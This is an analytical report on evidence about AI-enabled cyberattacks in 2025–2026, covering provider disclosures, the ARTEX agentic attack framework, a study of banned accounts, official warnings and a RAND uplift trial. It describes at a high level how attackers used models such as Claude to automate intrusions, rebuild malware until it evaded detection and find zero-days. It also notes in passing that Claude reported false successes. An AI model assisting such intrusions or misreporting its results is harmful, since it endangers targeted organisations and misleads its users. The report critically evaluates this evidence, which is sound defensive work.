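The questions about GTG-1002 are still mostly open. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), published in June, added that the group had used 30 ATT&CK techniques and had compromised critical infrastructure as well as government targets in several countries. These details also come from Anthropic, and they do not answer Easterly. Anthropic did change its practice in later disclosures, and its September 2026 report includes sections of indicators for several cases.

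### A low-skilled attacker and two espionage groups in 2026

Early in 2026, Amazon's security researchers reported on an attacker who broke into Fortinet devices using a lot of AI-assisted automation. Fortinet makes the FortiGate firewalls that many organisations put between their networks and the internet. Rosa Del Mar (2026), in a briefing that mentions the case, concludes that low-skilled attackers can now repeat one sequence of steps against many targets, moving on when the automation breaks and still succeeding often enough.

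This way of working makes it easier to break into whichever systems happen to be vulnerable, but it helps much less against a chosen target. If the automated steps work on 3 per cent of firewalls, an attacker who tries 1,000 would get into about 30 without understanding any of them. The same attacker would have only a 3 per cent chance against one particular tax office, and would not know what to do if those steps failed. Such attackers therefore threaten public bodies mostly by chance, when a body happens to have a firewall on which the steps work.

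Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes two groups with much more specific interests. The first, GTG-20006, spied on Ukrainian and other European governments, and on diplomats, defence organisations and drone makers. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments consider part of Russian foreign intelligence.

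GTG-20006 used AI at every stage. For reconnaissance, Claude identified the targets' email and remote-access systems and gathered public information to build lists of people to deceive. Claude also helped set up the phishing operation, which abused the genuine sign-in process of cloud email services. It then ran commands on victims' machines, collected passwords, moved through networks and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. People chose each target and otherwise intervened mainly to adjust the written instructions for the automated work.

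The group took more than 300,000 national identity records and the registry data of more than half a million companies from a North African government technology authority. It copied mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office, and targeted the WhatsApp accounts of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. Anthropic counted more than 20 targeted organisations. It presumably did not count every scan as targeting, because it also wrote that the group had scanned systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government bodies.

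In the North African case, the group got in with stolen passwords and doesn't seem to have needed a clever exploit. The AI saved the group effort in preparing and running the operation.

Anthropic was most worried about how GTG-20006 kept its malware hidden. AI agents checked whether security products had begun to detect the group's programs, and rebuilt any that were caught until they went undetected again. Normally a new detection slows the attacker because somebody has to rewrite the tool. Anthropic believes that AI has now shifted the burden back onto defenders, "at least in theory". That qualification is appropriate because Anthropic did not report how long a rebuild took, or how often a rebuilt program evaded the security software on a victim's machine.

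This case has some outside support. The group also attacked hotel guests through the companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, and Anthropic notes that Microsoft had published its own report on that method in July 2026. Two companies with access to different data had therefore described the same method. The GTG-1002 case had no such support in 2025.

### The students in Changsha

The second group, GTG-10007, consisted of Chinese speakers who probably live in Changsha, in Hunan province. Two of them were undergraduates at a school of computer and communication engineering. One of the two had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing at another for a job in offensive hacking. They sound more like people at the start of a professional career than novices, although Anthropic's report has a section headed "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers".

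The group ran its AI workflows in parallel, and some kept running while the group's members were away. One workflow surveyed the networks of foreign governments in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia. It stored what it learned from each round of scanning and used that record to select targets for the next round. Thirteen agents collected public material, including US military and government web pages, on a fixed schedule. The group's members developed the workflows, read the output, and took part in some of the intrusions.

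Another workflow searched for zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. It repeatedly examined the software of network appliances, proposed flaws, wrote exploits and tested them on lab copies. In one month it produced more than a dozen of what Anthropic calls "possible" zero-days. Some may be false, since Claude had often reported false successes to GTG-1002. But the group also researched a major security product and used its own lab to confirm several unknown vulnerabilities in it. It also had working exploits for several families of appliances.

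This is much stronger evidence about exploit development than anything in the Mexican case, because here the assistant helped find new flaws, while all 20 exploits in the Mexican case were for flaws that were already public. It still doesn't show how much effort the assistant saved, since nobody knows how many flaws these people would have found in a month without it.

The reported results against governments are modest compared with the group's tooling. GTG-10007 targeted around fifty organisations, including several government agencies, and took citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from one agency in Southeast Asia. It also tried its exploits on appliances belonging to several governments, but Anthropic did not report whether any of those attempts worked. Anthropic wrote that the group confined its hands-on intrusions "exclusively" to victims in China, which is hard to reconcile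 with the theft of the Southeast Asian records. An automated workflow may have retrieved them without a human operator.

Anthropic defines uplift in this report as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it, in terms of speed, scale and depth. The report describes in great detail what the actors did with AI, but hardly covers what they would have done without it. On that, it offers only Anthropic's judgement that a year earlier such campaigns would have required "many skilled operators". This is believable for GTG-10007, which ran at least five lines of work at once, but less obviously so for GTG-20006, because Russian intelligence presumably has plenty of skilled operators.

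The report is more careful about autonomy. Several of the worst compromises came from operations in which a person directed every step, so a more autonomous attack is not necessarily a more harmful one. People also kept control of choosing targets and reviewing results. And Anthropic found that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. They used stolen passwords, unpatched devices, exposed services and phishing. (A zero-day is a new flaw, but attackers have been exploiting new flaws for decades.)

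### Google's reports and the "fully automated" attack

Google makes an AI assistant, Gemini, and its Mandiant unit investigates break-ins at other organisations. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) therefore covers the misuse of other companies' AI as well as Google's. Mandiant's investigators can usually see the victim's network but not the attacker's conversations with the AI, the reverse of Anthropic's position.

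In May 2026, Google identified the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI, according to its *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*. The attacker had planned to use the exploit widely, but Google thinks that finding it may have prevented this.

The September report gives one of the few recorded durations of a whole operation. An attacker, apparently after money, broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used a coding chatbot and some written instructions to set up a group of AI agents there. The agents then harvested thousands of credentials. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* gives the time as under six hours and notes that the troubleshooting needed no operator. It is not entirely clear when the six hours began, but ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* seems to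 include planning and building the system. Doing all of that in six hours would be far more impressive than only harvesting the credentials, which ordinary scripts can also do quickly.

The title of ITPro's article comes from John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, who added that the attackers' operations "have benefited". Defenders can reasonably assume this when planning, but it is not a finding about how large the benefit was.

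In November 2026, Google reported what it believes is the first attack that AI ran from beginning to end. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system Google named "exploit_agent". When a software maker publishes a fix, the system infers what the flaw was, drafts an exploit and uses it. Data on the attackers' server suggested that they targeted French media, entertainment and education websites. None of the reported targets is a government body, but public bodies run the same kinds of widely used software.

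The claim to be "first" needs some care, since Anthropic had used the word a year earlier for an attack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". In that attack, GTG-1002's operators approved each break-in, whereas exploit_agent apparently needed no approval. But the Google statement that Otto quotes is narrower than the headline, because it refers to automating "vulnerability discovery and exploitation" and not to everything an intruder might do. People also wrote or assembled the system, and one of its files included instructions on where to enter the access keys for the AI models.

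The tools that made attackers faster also leave conspicuous traces even when they succeed, Google found, so defenders who are watching can notice them. Many automated exploits don't succeed. After the makers of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most of them did not work, and AI had probably written them. Counting those as new attack tools would badly overestimate what attackers gained.

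Google also found attackers using publicly available attack frameworks against a US aerospace organisation and organisations in Asia. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says*, adds that Chinese and North Korean hackers are using AI to analyse stolen information, impersonate recruiters and spread through networks. Of these uses, only spreading through networks would have been unfamiliar in 2024. Google's earlier reports described AI mainly as a way to speed up work that people directed.

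### The study of 832 banned accounts

Individual cases can't show what attackers usually do with an assistant, and Anthropic describes its September cases as notable examples, not typical misuse. Guru and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, provide better evidence. They studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched the users' actions to techniques in ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations, about 17 per account.

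| What the account used Claude for | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing capabilities, mostly malware | 69% |
| Hiding or disguising files | 65% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 56% |
| Weakening the victim's defences | 55% |
| Moving between machines in a network | 6.5% |

Most of these people wanted help building malware. Of the 574 accounts in the first row, 560 were used to develop it, so the 69 per cent is not a measure of exploit development. Only 54 accounts used Claude to move from one machine to another. Eighty per cent used Claude Code, but users of Claude Code, the chatbot and the developer interface had nearly the same risk on average.

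The low figure for movement between machines has several possible explanations. Attackers may find the assistant less useful for this, or may prefer ordinary tools. Many may never have got into a network. Anthropic also bans accounts, so if it catches someone writing malware in the first week, it can't see what that person would have asked for in the third.

The study's most quoted result is that the share of accounts counted as medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second. The meaning of this rise depends on how the risk score works.

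Guru and colleagues score each account from 0 to 100 by adding ratings for how threatening the user seems, how much the model contributed to the requested harm, and how much damage resulted or could have resulted. Traditional formulas for cyber risk instead multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack that lacks any one of them fails.

A hypothetical user has clear criminal intentions and gets Claude to produce working malware, but has no known victim. If each part is worth up to 10 points, the user might score 9, 9 and 0. Multiplying the scores gives 0 out of 1,000 and drops the user from the list, while adding them gives 18 out of 30 and keeps the user near the top. Addition is clearly better for a company deciding which accounts to investigate, because the company would like to find this user before there is a victim.

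However, the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed, as Guru and colleagues say. The rise from 33 to 56 per cent therefore means that a larger share of the banned accounts looked worrying, but it doesn't show that more of them broke into anything. The study also lists growth in the number of attackers using AI among its key findings, but these figures can't show that because both are shares of a sample.

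The evidence about movement between machines is also somewhat circular. Accounts that moved between machines had an average score of 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts, and Guru and colleagues present such movement as the strongest marker of a high-risk user. But hands-on activities of this kind also carry the most weight in the scoring. The researchers tested whether the score merely reflected technical skill and found that removing skill hardly changed the ranking of the accounts. That result is reassuring about skill, but it does not resolve the circularity about movement.

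### Who gets caught

Every figure in a provider disclosure covers only the misusers the company caught. The researchers narrowed the sample further to the 832 accounts with enough detail to match to techniques. This may be one reason Claude Code is so prominent, since a long session in which an agent runs commands probably leaves more to classify than a few questions in a chat window.

Changes over time are even harder to interpret, because a company's ability to catch misusers also changes. Suppose that in each half-year 200 people misuse an assistant in risky ways and 800 in minor ways. In the first half-year the company catches 50 of the risky users and 100 of the minor ones, so risky users make up 50 of 150 bans, or 33 per cent. The company then gets better at spotting risky behaviour, and in the second half-year it catches 127 risky users and 100 minor ones, so the share rises to 127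 of 227, or 56 per cent. These percentages match those in Anthropic's study, although the number of misusers of each kind in this example stayed the same.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. Anthropic began developing a new classifier and added another detection method after the extortion case of August 2025, and it improved its cyber classifiers again after GTG-1002. The timing is consistent with this explanation, since both rounds of changes came near or after the middle of the study period, and both would tend to catch more of the serious users.

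Still, detection would have had to improve a great deal to explain the whole change. In the example, the company goes from catching 25 per cent of risky users to catching 64 per cent, while the share of minor users it catches stays the same. It seems more likely that detection improved and the number of risky users also grew. If that number had grown by half, to 300, the company would have needed to catch only 42 per cent of them to ban the same 127. The published shares fit both explanations equally well.

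Guru and colleagues have a second piece of evidence for a real change. Between the two halves of the year, requests about finding accounts inside a network rose by 8.9 per cent and those about automated data theft by 6.2 per cent, while those about developing capabilities fell by 12 per cent. This pattern is consistent with attackers moving from preparation to live operations, but also with detectors getting better at recognising live operations.

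Anthropic's sample could also understate the problem if the more capable attackers are switching to other companies' models or to models they run themselves. The agent whose logs Unit 42 read relied mainly on DeepSeek, and exploit_agent used some models on the attackers' own machines, where no provider could monitor them. When an attacker uses several commercial products, each company sees only its own share of the attack. In Mexico, for example, the intruder split the work between Claude and GPT-4.1.

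Anthropic could remove some of this uncertainty by running its detection methods from early 2025 on conversations from early 2026 and counting how many risky accounts they would have caught. If the share still rose from 33 to something like 56 per cent, better detection would be a poor explanation for the rise. Nobody outside the company has the conversations needed to run this test.

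## What do the official warnings of late 2026 establish?

Government cyber agencies, unlike AI companies, mostly see intrusions from the victim's side, because public bodies call them for help after one. Between late October and early December 2026, agencies in Canada and the United States issued five warnings about attackers who use AI to automate their work. These warnings are the best evidence that the practice has reached ordinary government networks, although they contain few numbers.

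### Five warnings in six weeks

The first warning came from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security on 25 October. Its *Cyber threat bulletin* (2026) described a campaign in which Storm-0940 used ARTEX, an agentic offensive framework, against hundreds of organisations. Storm-0940 is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that it considers aligned with the Chinese state. According to the centre, people still chose the targets, set the objectives and oversaw the operation, but they could now delegate more of the remaining work. The centre thought sophisticated defenders could still detect much of this activity because it was noisy, but it expected detection to get harder.

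The FBI followed on 13 November with an alert about ARTEX, most of which appears in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026). It said various attackers had used the framework since at least August, in sectors including government, defence and energy. It singled out two campaigns, neither aimed mainly at governments. In one, attackers took the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In the other, they went through ConnectWise, which makes IT management software, and tried to sign in to the cloud systems of more than 2,250 downstream organisations.

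About a week later, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security reported in *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026) that servers running ARTEX had been targeting Canadian organisations for several months. It did not attribute the activity to anyone, and it cautioned that being targeted does not mean being compromised.

CISA's alert about "numerous incidents", which opened this account, is dated 30 November and names ARTEX and four other frameworks.

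Finally, on 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) widened the subject from ARTEX to the whole class of tools and added law enforcement to the list of targets. It dated the campaigns to "at least October", although the bureau's November alert had dated the malicious use of ARTEX to August. The December warning may refer to newer campaigns.

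Some of the five warnings are linked, so they are not five independent bodies of evidence. The Canadian centre contributed to CISA's alert, and CISA refers readers to the FBI's November alert and to Canada's advisory. Some of the claims are first-hand, such as CISA's statement that it responded to incidents. Others, including the best-known figure about speed, seem to come from a private company.

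### "Super intelligence"

The FBI's December notice uses "Super Intelligence", or "SI", throughout to mean AI, as does CISA when it defines agentic offensive frameworks as software that uses "super intelligence (SI) agents". Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term.

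The change from "AI" to "superintelligence" can mislead readers, because "superintelligence" usually refers to a hypothetical intellect that goes beyond human abilities. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, notes that some agencies still write "AI". The Canadian warnings do too, so someone who read the Canadian advisory and then the FBI's December notice could easily conclude that attackers had acquired far more powerful tools in two weeks, even though the tools are the same.

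### What ARTEX is, and how many copies are running

ARTEX is a program for penetration testing, which means attacking an organisation's systems with its permission to find weak points. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and a group of AI agents divides the work and carries it out. Its developer said it was meant for learning and authorised tests. After reports of abuse, the developer withdrew it on 8 October and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it.

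The FBI says ARTEX appeared in July 2026, while Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, says August. The two dates may be only days apart, because the FBI also described the tool's popularity over its first ten weeks, and ten weeks before the withdrawal was 30 July.

Several companies have tried to count the copies in use. Each running copy has a control page, or console, and some consoles are visible from the open internet. Lake's *ARTEX* (2026), written for the internet-scanning company Censys, reported 1,465 machines with exposed consoles in early November. The FBI wrote "over 1,600" and, according to Greig, was citing Censys, so it may have used an updated count. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) gives a much larger figure of 8,427 consoles, found by researchers at the security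 company Intezer.

Intezer's number is larger partly because it covers every console seen between 1 June and 24 November. About 4,200 were online in the last week of that period. Intezer also counted internet addresses rather than operators. The median console stayed reachable for eight days, and an operator who changed addresses that often between the withdrawal and 24 November would appear about six times.

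Many of the consoles belong to security researchers and to professionals who attack their clients' systems with permission. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that at least a tenth of the 1,465 copies in the Censys count were used alongside other malicious tools. That is at least about 150 copies, and the scans miss every copy behind a firewall.

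ARTEX kept spreading after its developer withdrew it, and about 90 per cent of the consoles Intezer found first appeared after the withdrawal. The Hacker News presents this as the withdrawal backfiring, but the figure doesn't show whether the withdrawal sped up the spread, because Microsoft, the FBI and others were publicising ARTEX in the same weeks. That publicity must have drawn in attackers and also researchers who wanted to study the program.

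The counts are even less useful for estimating the number of attacks. Storm-0940, a single group, targeted hundreds of organisations, while a researcher's copy may never have touched anyone else's network. The same problem affects the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's finding that ARTEX accounted for about 46 per cent of the AI-enabled attack infrastructure it had identified worldwide. This is a share of machines, and the other machines could have caused most of the harm or hardly any.

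### Under three hours

The FBI wrote in its November alert that some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access (an administrator's permissions) in under three hours. Canada's October bulletin has the same figure.

Both agencies seem to have taken the figure from Microsoft's 21 October report on Storm-0940, which Greig (2026) summarises in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*. In December, Greig wrote that Canadian officials had dealt with such incidents themselves, but the October bulletin gives the figure only for Storm-0940. So although the figure appears in warnings from two governments, it probably describes one group's fastest break-ins, as seen by one company.

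Microsoft said that most of the group's targeting failed, but its three-hour figure covers only "multiple instances" of success and so leaves out the effort that went into the failures. Another Chinese group, which the security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda, used ARTEX in October against more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries on several continents. The attackers planted malware at nine of them, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026). If each target had needed ten minutes of somebody's attention (an invented figure), the group would have spent nearly four hours of human work for each organisation where it planted malware.

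The three-hour figure also lacks a clear baseline, because none of the five warnings gives a time for the same attackers without the framework. Some break-ins were always quick. MexicanMafia boasted of getting into Mexico City's court system in 10 to 15 minutes, apparently without AI. Three hours is impressive mainly if a group can achieve it at many organisations at once, with few people supervising.

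In its November advisory, the Canadian centre wrote that reconnaissance and exploitation "that once took days or weeks can now take minutes". The passage describes what agentic AI has the potential to do, and the centre gave no case or measurement to support it. Dragos estimated a smaller reduction for the Monterrey water utility, from days or weeks to hours. That estimate is much better supported because Dragos had the attacker's files.

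Greig reports that the ConnectWise attack involved 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute. This is Microsoft's most striking number but probably its least informative, because a simple script can work that fast, and attackers had such scripts long before they had language models. Most of the attempts were also wasted, since the system responded that the account was locked in nearly 98 per cent of the activity. At the full rate, the roughly 111,000 failures on 11 October would have taken only about 38 minutes.

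Microsoft argues more persuasively that agents work through nights, weekends and holidays and can try several routes at once. Anthropic reported that GTG-1002's operators mostly kept office hours, which suggests that attackers were not yet getting the full benefit of this in 2025. If Storm-0940 did get that benefit, ARTEX saved it a lot of staff time, though Microsoft did not estimate how much.

### Old techniques, but more systems under attack

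Canada's October bulletin reported that none of Storm-0940's techniques were new, which supports CISA's judgement that the frameworks add only speed and scale. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre titled its alert "Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster", and CISA recommends it. The agencies work closely together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. However, Dragos and Anthropic corroborate the judgement, having reached much the same conclusion from attackers' files and conversations.

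CISA's statement has exceptions. According to Greig, Amazon reported in late November that Chinese hackers had used Cairn, another framework on CISA's list, to breach several universities in Asia, and had allegedly discovered a zero-day in the process. The students in Changsha had also found previously unknown flaws with Claude's help. CISA's statement is therefore best read as a description of the incidents the agency has handled, not as a limit on what the tools can do.

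CISA also wrote that the frameworks increase "the variety of attack paths pursued". This is in slight tension with the claim that only speed and scale change. The FBI's November alert helps to reconcile the two. The bureau wrote that ARTEX is particularly good at finding systems that receive less attention than an organisation's main website, such as supplier portals, staff applications and old services.

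A town hall might have a well-maintained website and a forgotten parking-permit portal with a flaw that has been known since 2019. Any competent intruder could have broken into the portal since then, but finding it meant searching everything the town had ever put online, and nobody thought that worth the time. If software does the searching, the portal becomes a likely way in, even though the flaw and the technique are both seven years old. For small public bodies with a lot of old software, this may well matter more than whether a break-in takes three hours or three days.

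The FBI also made the stronger claim that ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets. This may be true, but the best-documented users are not beginners. Storm-0940 has been active since 2021, and Vapor Panda is an established group. The FBI's alert gives no example of a beginner who used the tool to break into a government's systems.

### How many incidents are "numerous"?

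CISA wrote "numerous" without giving a number and, as The Hacker News points out, did not separate attempts from actual break-ins. The FBI's December notice gave no count either. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, adds that the bureau did not identify the agencies targeted or the people responsible, and announced no arrests.

Investigators also struggle to tell whether a framework was involved at all. ARTEX runs on the attacker's own server and leaves no copy of itself on the victim's machines, so investigators usually have to infer its use from the traffic. The FBI's list of signs includes very quick decisions and rapid changes to failed requests. These signs are sensible, but ordinary automated tools also produce fast bursts of traffic, and an attacker who slows an agent down may look like a person. CISA's investigators could be counting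 some incidents that involved no AI and missing others that did. It is hard to say which error is larger without knowing how they classified the incidents.

Even so, the statement deserves considerable weight, because CISA handles these incidents itself, has no AI product to sell, and has an interest in not sending federal agencies after an imaginary problem. It is reasonable to conclude that by November 2026 attackers had repeatedly used these frameworks against American public bodies at every level of government.

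### The government breaches of autumn 2026

Many governments disclosed breaches in the same weeks as the warnings. The public evidence about AI's role differs greatly from one breach to the next, so the warnings do not necessarily apply to all of them.

Canada issued the clearest official statement. On 30 November, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Statement from the Office of the Chief Information Officer* (2026) announced that the government had detected unauthorised activity in its networks over several weeks, which "appears to be the result of malicious cyber threat actors using AI-enabled tools". "In its networks" means that somebody got in, which is more than CISA's word "incidents" establishes. "Appears" makes the explanation provisional. The statement does not identify a tool, department or culprit, or specify whether anyone's information was affected.

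(Canada had published an earlier statement, on 29 September, about suspicious activity aimed at public websites, some of them the government's. That one mentioned suspected AI agents, but it concerned targeting, so it should not be added to the November intrusions.)

The European Commission belongs in the same group as Canada, since Greig refers to its confirmation of a cyberattack that used AI. The unnamed American bodies in CISA's alert also belong in this group. Microsoft has also reported that Storm-0940 broke into unnamed government organisations. Its report at least links a particular group and tool to successful break-ins, although a company's finding is not an official statement.

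For most of the named American victims, the only connection to AI is timing. Greig lists recent disclosures by the departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture, and by the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the federal courts and the FBI. Greig accurately writes that CISA's advisory came "amid" these incidents, but a hurried reader will take that to mean that AI caused them.

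CISA's alert is not evidence about the Pentagon or court breaches, because the federal incidents it reported were at *civilian executive branch* agencies. The Pentagon is not civilian, and the courts are not part of the executive branch. Attackers may have used AI in those breaches too, but showing that would require separate evidence. The Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture departments do fall within CISA's category. It seems quite likely that the "numerous" incidents include at least one of these departments, though nobody has said publicly which.

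Britain's case also rests on timing. In late November, the government took services offline after what The Record, the news site that published Greig's article, called a "cyber incident". That term does not indicate whether AI was involved.

Skinner reports that widespread technology outages in the autumn affected Microsoft platforms and systems at several federal agencies, including the National Security Agency, and that officials attributed most of them to technical faults rather than attacks. The Agriculture Department, however, reported a security incident.

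Claims that rest on unnamed officials are weaker evidence than an official statement but stronger than a coincidence of dates. An anonymous official may know exactly what happened, but readers cannot check who is speaking or how much that person knows. The evidence for the reported Chinese link to the breaches at the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department is at best this strong. Even if the link is real, it does not show that the attackers used AI. Storm-0940 was active for about five years before ARTEX existed, so a Chinese group could have carried out these breaches by older means.

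Finding ARTEX in an intrusion is also poor evidence of Chinese involvement, because anyone can use the tool. Its developer is Chinese, and about 80 per cent of the exposed consoles with a readable title were in Chinese. But The Hacker News notes that a console's language reflects the version somebody installed and may not be the language they speak. Microsoft based its attribution of the ConnectWise attack on more specific evidence, a match between internet addresses that ConnectWise had published and those in Microsoft's own investigations.

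In October, China's foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning denied any knowledge of the attacks on Asian financial institutions, Greig reports. Her denial came before the CIA's breach became public and does not address the American agencies. A denial that did would not settle much, because governments routinely deny espionage whether or not they are responsible.

### Which AI models were the frameworks using?

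A framework like ARTEX is built for attacks but has no AI model of its own, so its users connect it to one that someone else makes. The FBI's November alert lists Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi among the models that ARTEX can work with. These are general-purpose models that people use every day to draft letters and fix spreadsheets.

The FBI reported that, in an analysis of copies of ARTEX under attackers' control, Chinese models were the most common and DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. The bureau attributed their popularity to a balance of capability and low cost, and to weak safeguards. Unit 42 likewise found that the attacker's agent whose logs it read relied mainly on DeepSeek. However, the FBI gave no percentages and did not say how many copies the analysis covered.

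The AI model used in the government breaches is unknown. CISA's alert and the Canadian government's statement about its own networks don't name one, so neither document shows whether ChatGPT or Claude made it easier to break into a particular ministry or agency.

The warnings are therefore only indirect evidence about general-purpose assistants. They show that ordinary language models, including cheap ones, can run large parts of an intrusion once somebody has built the right software around them. They do not show how much of the reduction in effort comes from the model and how much from that software. Storm-0940 might have gained very little from using the same model in a chat window.

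Greig describes an Amazon study of Chinese-linked groups that used ARTEX to steal credentials for AI models, then used the stolen access to search for more credentials. The victims paid for the AI, so it cost the attackers almost nothing. The model's provider would have seen the activity under a legitimate customer's name, which makes the attacker harder to find by looking for suspicious accounts.

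## Do people attack better with a chatbot at hand?

Incident files and official warnings don't show how well attackers would have done without a chatbot, but a randomised trial can estimate this, at least for volunteers attacking practice systems. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models, commissioned such a trial from RAND, and Aguirre and colleagues ran it between September 2025 and January 2026.

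### The RAND trial

The trial had 157 participants in several skill tiers. The main results compare novices with "technical" participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. Half of the participants could use AI and half could not, with about 78 people in each group. They worked on three attack chains of differing difficulty, covering network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sperisen and colleagues report that participants used them as chatbots and had eight hours. Because the control group had no AI, the trial estimates the whole effect of having a 2025 chatbot, not the difference between models.

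Most differences between the groups in completing a whole chain were not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points and the share of technical participants by 5 points. Among people who finished a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, and technical participants with AI were 1.4 times as fast as those without it. These speed differences were not significant either.

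Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and the motivation to continue. A gain in basic skills would carry over to real attackers, but a gain in motivation might not, because a bored volunteer may need encouragement to get past the first hour, while someone hoping to extort half a million dollars presumably doesn't.

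The pattern could also be partly due to the questions forming a chain. Everyone attempts the first question, but only those who get through it reach the later ones. If a dozen people in each group reach the sixth question, even a large benefit there would be hard to detect.

Half of the 78 participants with AI had a model refuse to answer, and 40 per cent of those (about 16 people) needed three or more follow-ups. RAND found that this made participants less efficient, so the same models would probably have helped more without refusals. But attackers who use commercial chatbots will also meet refusals, so an estimate of how much these products help should include their effect. The trial is weaker evidence about attackers who switch to a model that refuses less often.

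### Why "insignificant" does not mean "no effect"

A result is statistically significant, at the usual 5 per cent level, if a difference at least that large would occur less than 5 per cent of the time by chance alone. A small trial can easily fail to reach significance even when the AI helps. A trial's power is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80 per cent.

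The power of a trial with 157 people is easy to estimate. Assume that all of them try one chain, that they split evenly between the groups, and that about half of them succeed. The smallest difference that the trial would reliably detect is then:

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 78.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 78.5) ≈ 2.8 × 0.08 ≈ 0.22, or 22 percentage points

The square root is the typical difference that luck alone would produce between the two groups, about 8 points. A difference must be at least 1.96 times that amount to count as significant, and the 0.84 is the extra margin a real difference needs to have an 80 per cent chance of reaching significance. A real gain of 15 points would be very bad for defenders, and this trial would miss it about half the time. Reliably detecting a 10-point gain would take nearly 800 people.

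The estimate is even less precise for any one skill tier. If half of the participants were novices (assumed here for the arithmetic), each group would have about 39 of them. The 18-point gain would then have a margin of error of about 22 points either way, so the data would be compatible with anything from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 40. If the true gain were 18 points, a trial of that size would produce a statistically significant result only about one time in three.

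The trial is therefore poor evidence that chatbots did nothing for novices. It is also poor evidence that novices gained more than technical people, because the gap between 18 and 5 points has an even wider margin of error than either figure alone. RAND calls it only "limited evidence", which seems right.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends reporting the size of an effect with its range of uncertainty instead of sorting results into significant and insignificant. That would help a lot here, but the paper also recommends a much stricter threshold for new causal claims, 0.5 per cent instead of 5. This raises the smallest difference that a trial with 157 people could reliably detect from 22 points to about 29. A strict threshold suits a company that wants to advertise its product, because it guards against claiming a benefit that isn't there.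 When the worry is that a product helps criminals, missing an effect is the more dangerous mistake, and a strict threshold makes it more likely.

The trial does support a fairly firm conclusion that 2025 chatbots did not enable most people to finish the harder chains in eight hours. If none of 78 people with AI had finished a chain, the true success rate for people like them would very probably be below 4 per cent. RAND's wording is "nearly all unable", so the upper limit is a little higher.

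### The trouble with timing only the finishers

Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, but the AI can change who finishes, so those who finish in each group may differ.

Suppose four people would need 4, 6, 10 and 14 hours to complete a challenge without help, and the time limit is eight hours. Two of them finish, in 5 hours on average. With an assistant that halves their times, all four finish, in 2, 3, 5 and 7 hours, or 4.25 on average. Everyone works twice as fast, but the average time among finishers falls by only 15%, because it now includes two slower people who would have run out of time without the assistant.

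The error can also make a chatbot appear to speed people up when it doesn't. For example, four people might finish a task unaided in 2, 3, 6 and 7 hours, an average of 4.5. With a chatbot, the two fastest take just as long as before, and the two slowest follow a wrong answer until time runs out. The average among those who finish falls to 2.5 hours, so the chatbot appears to make people 1.8 times as fast.

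In RAND's trial, more novices finished the easiest chain with AI than without it, so the first kind of error seems more likely and 2.2 may be too low. But hardly anyone finished the harder chains, so the 2.2 figure must come mostly from the easiest chain and from few people. A fairer comparison would include everyone, for example by comparing the share of each full group that had finished after two hours, four hours and so on.

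### NeuroGrid, a contest with a thousand teams

The training company Hack The Box held a 72-hour capture-the-flag contest called NeuroGrid in November 2025. The company's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human oversight with 958 teams that used none. All the teams faced the same 36 challenges. About 73 per cent of the AI teams solved at least one, against 46 per cent of the human-only teams.

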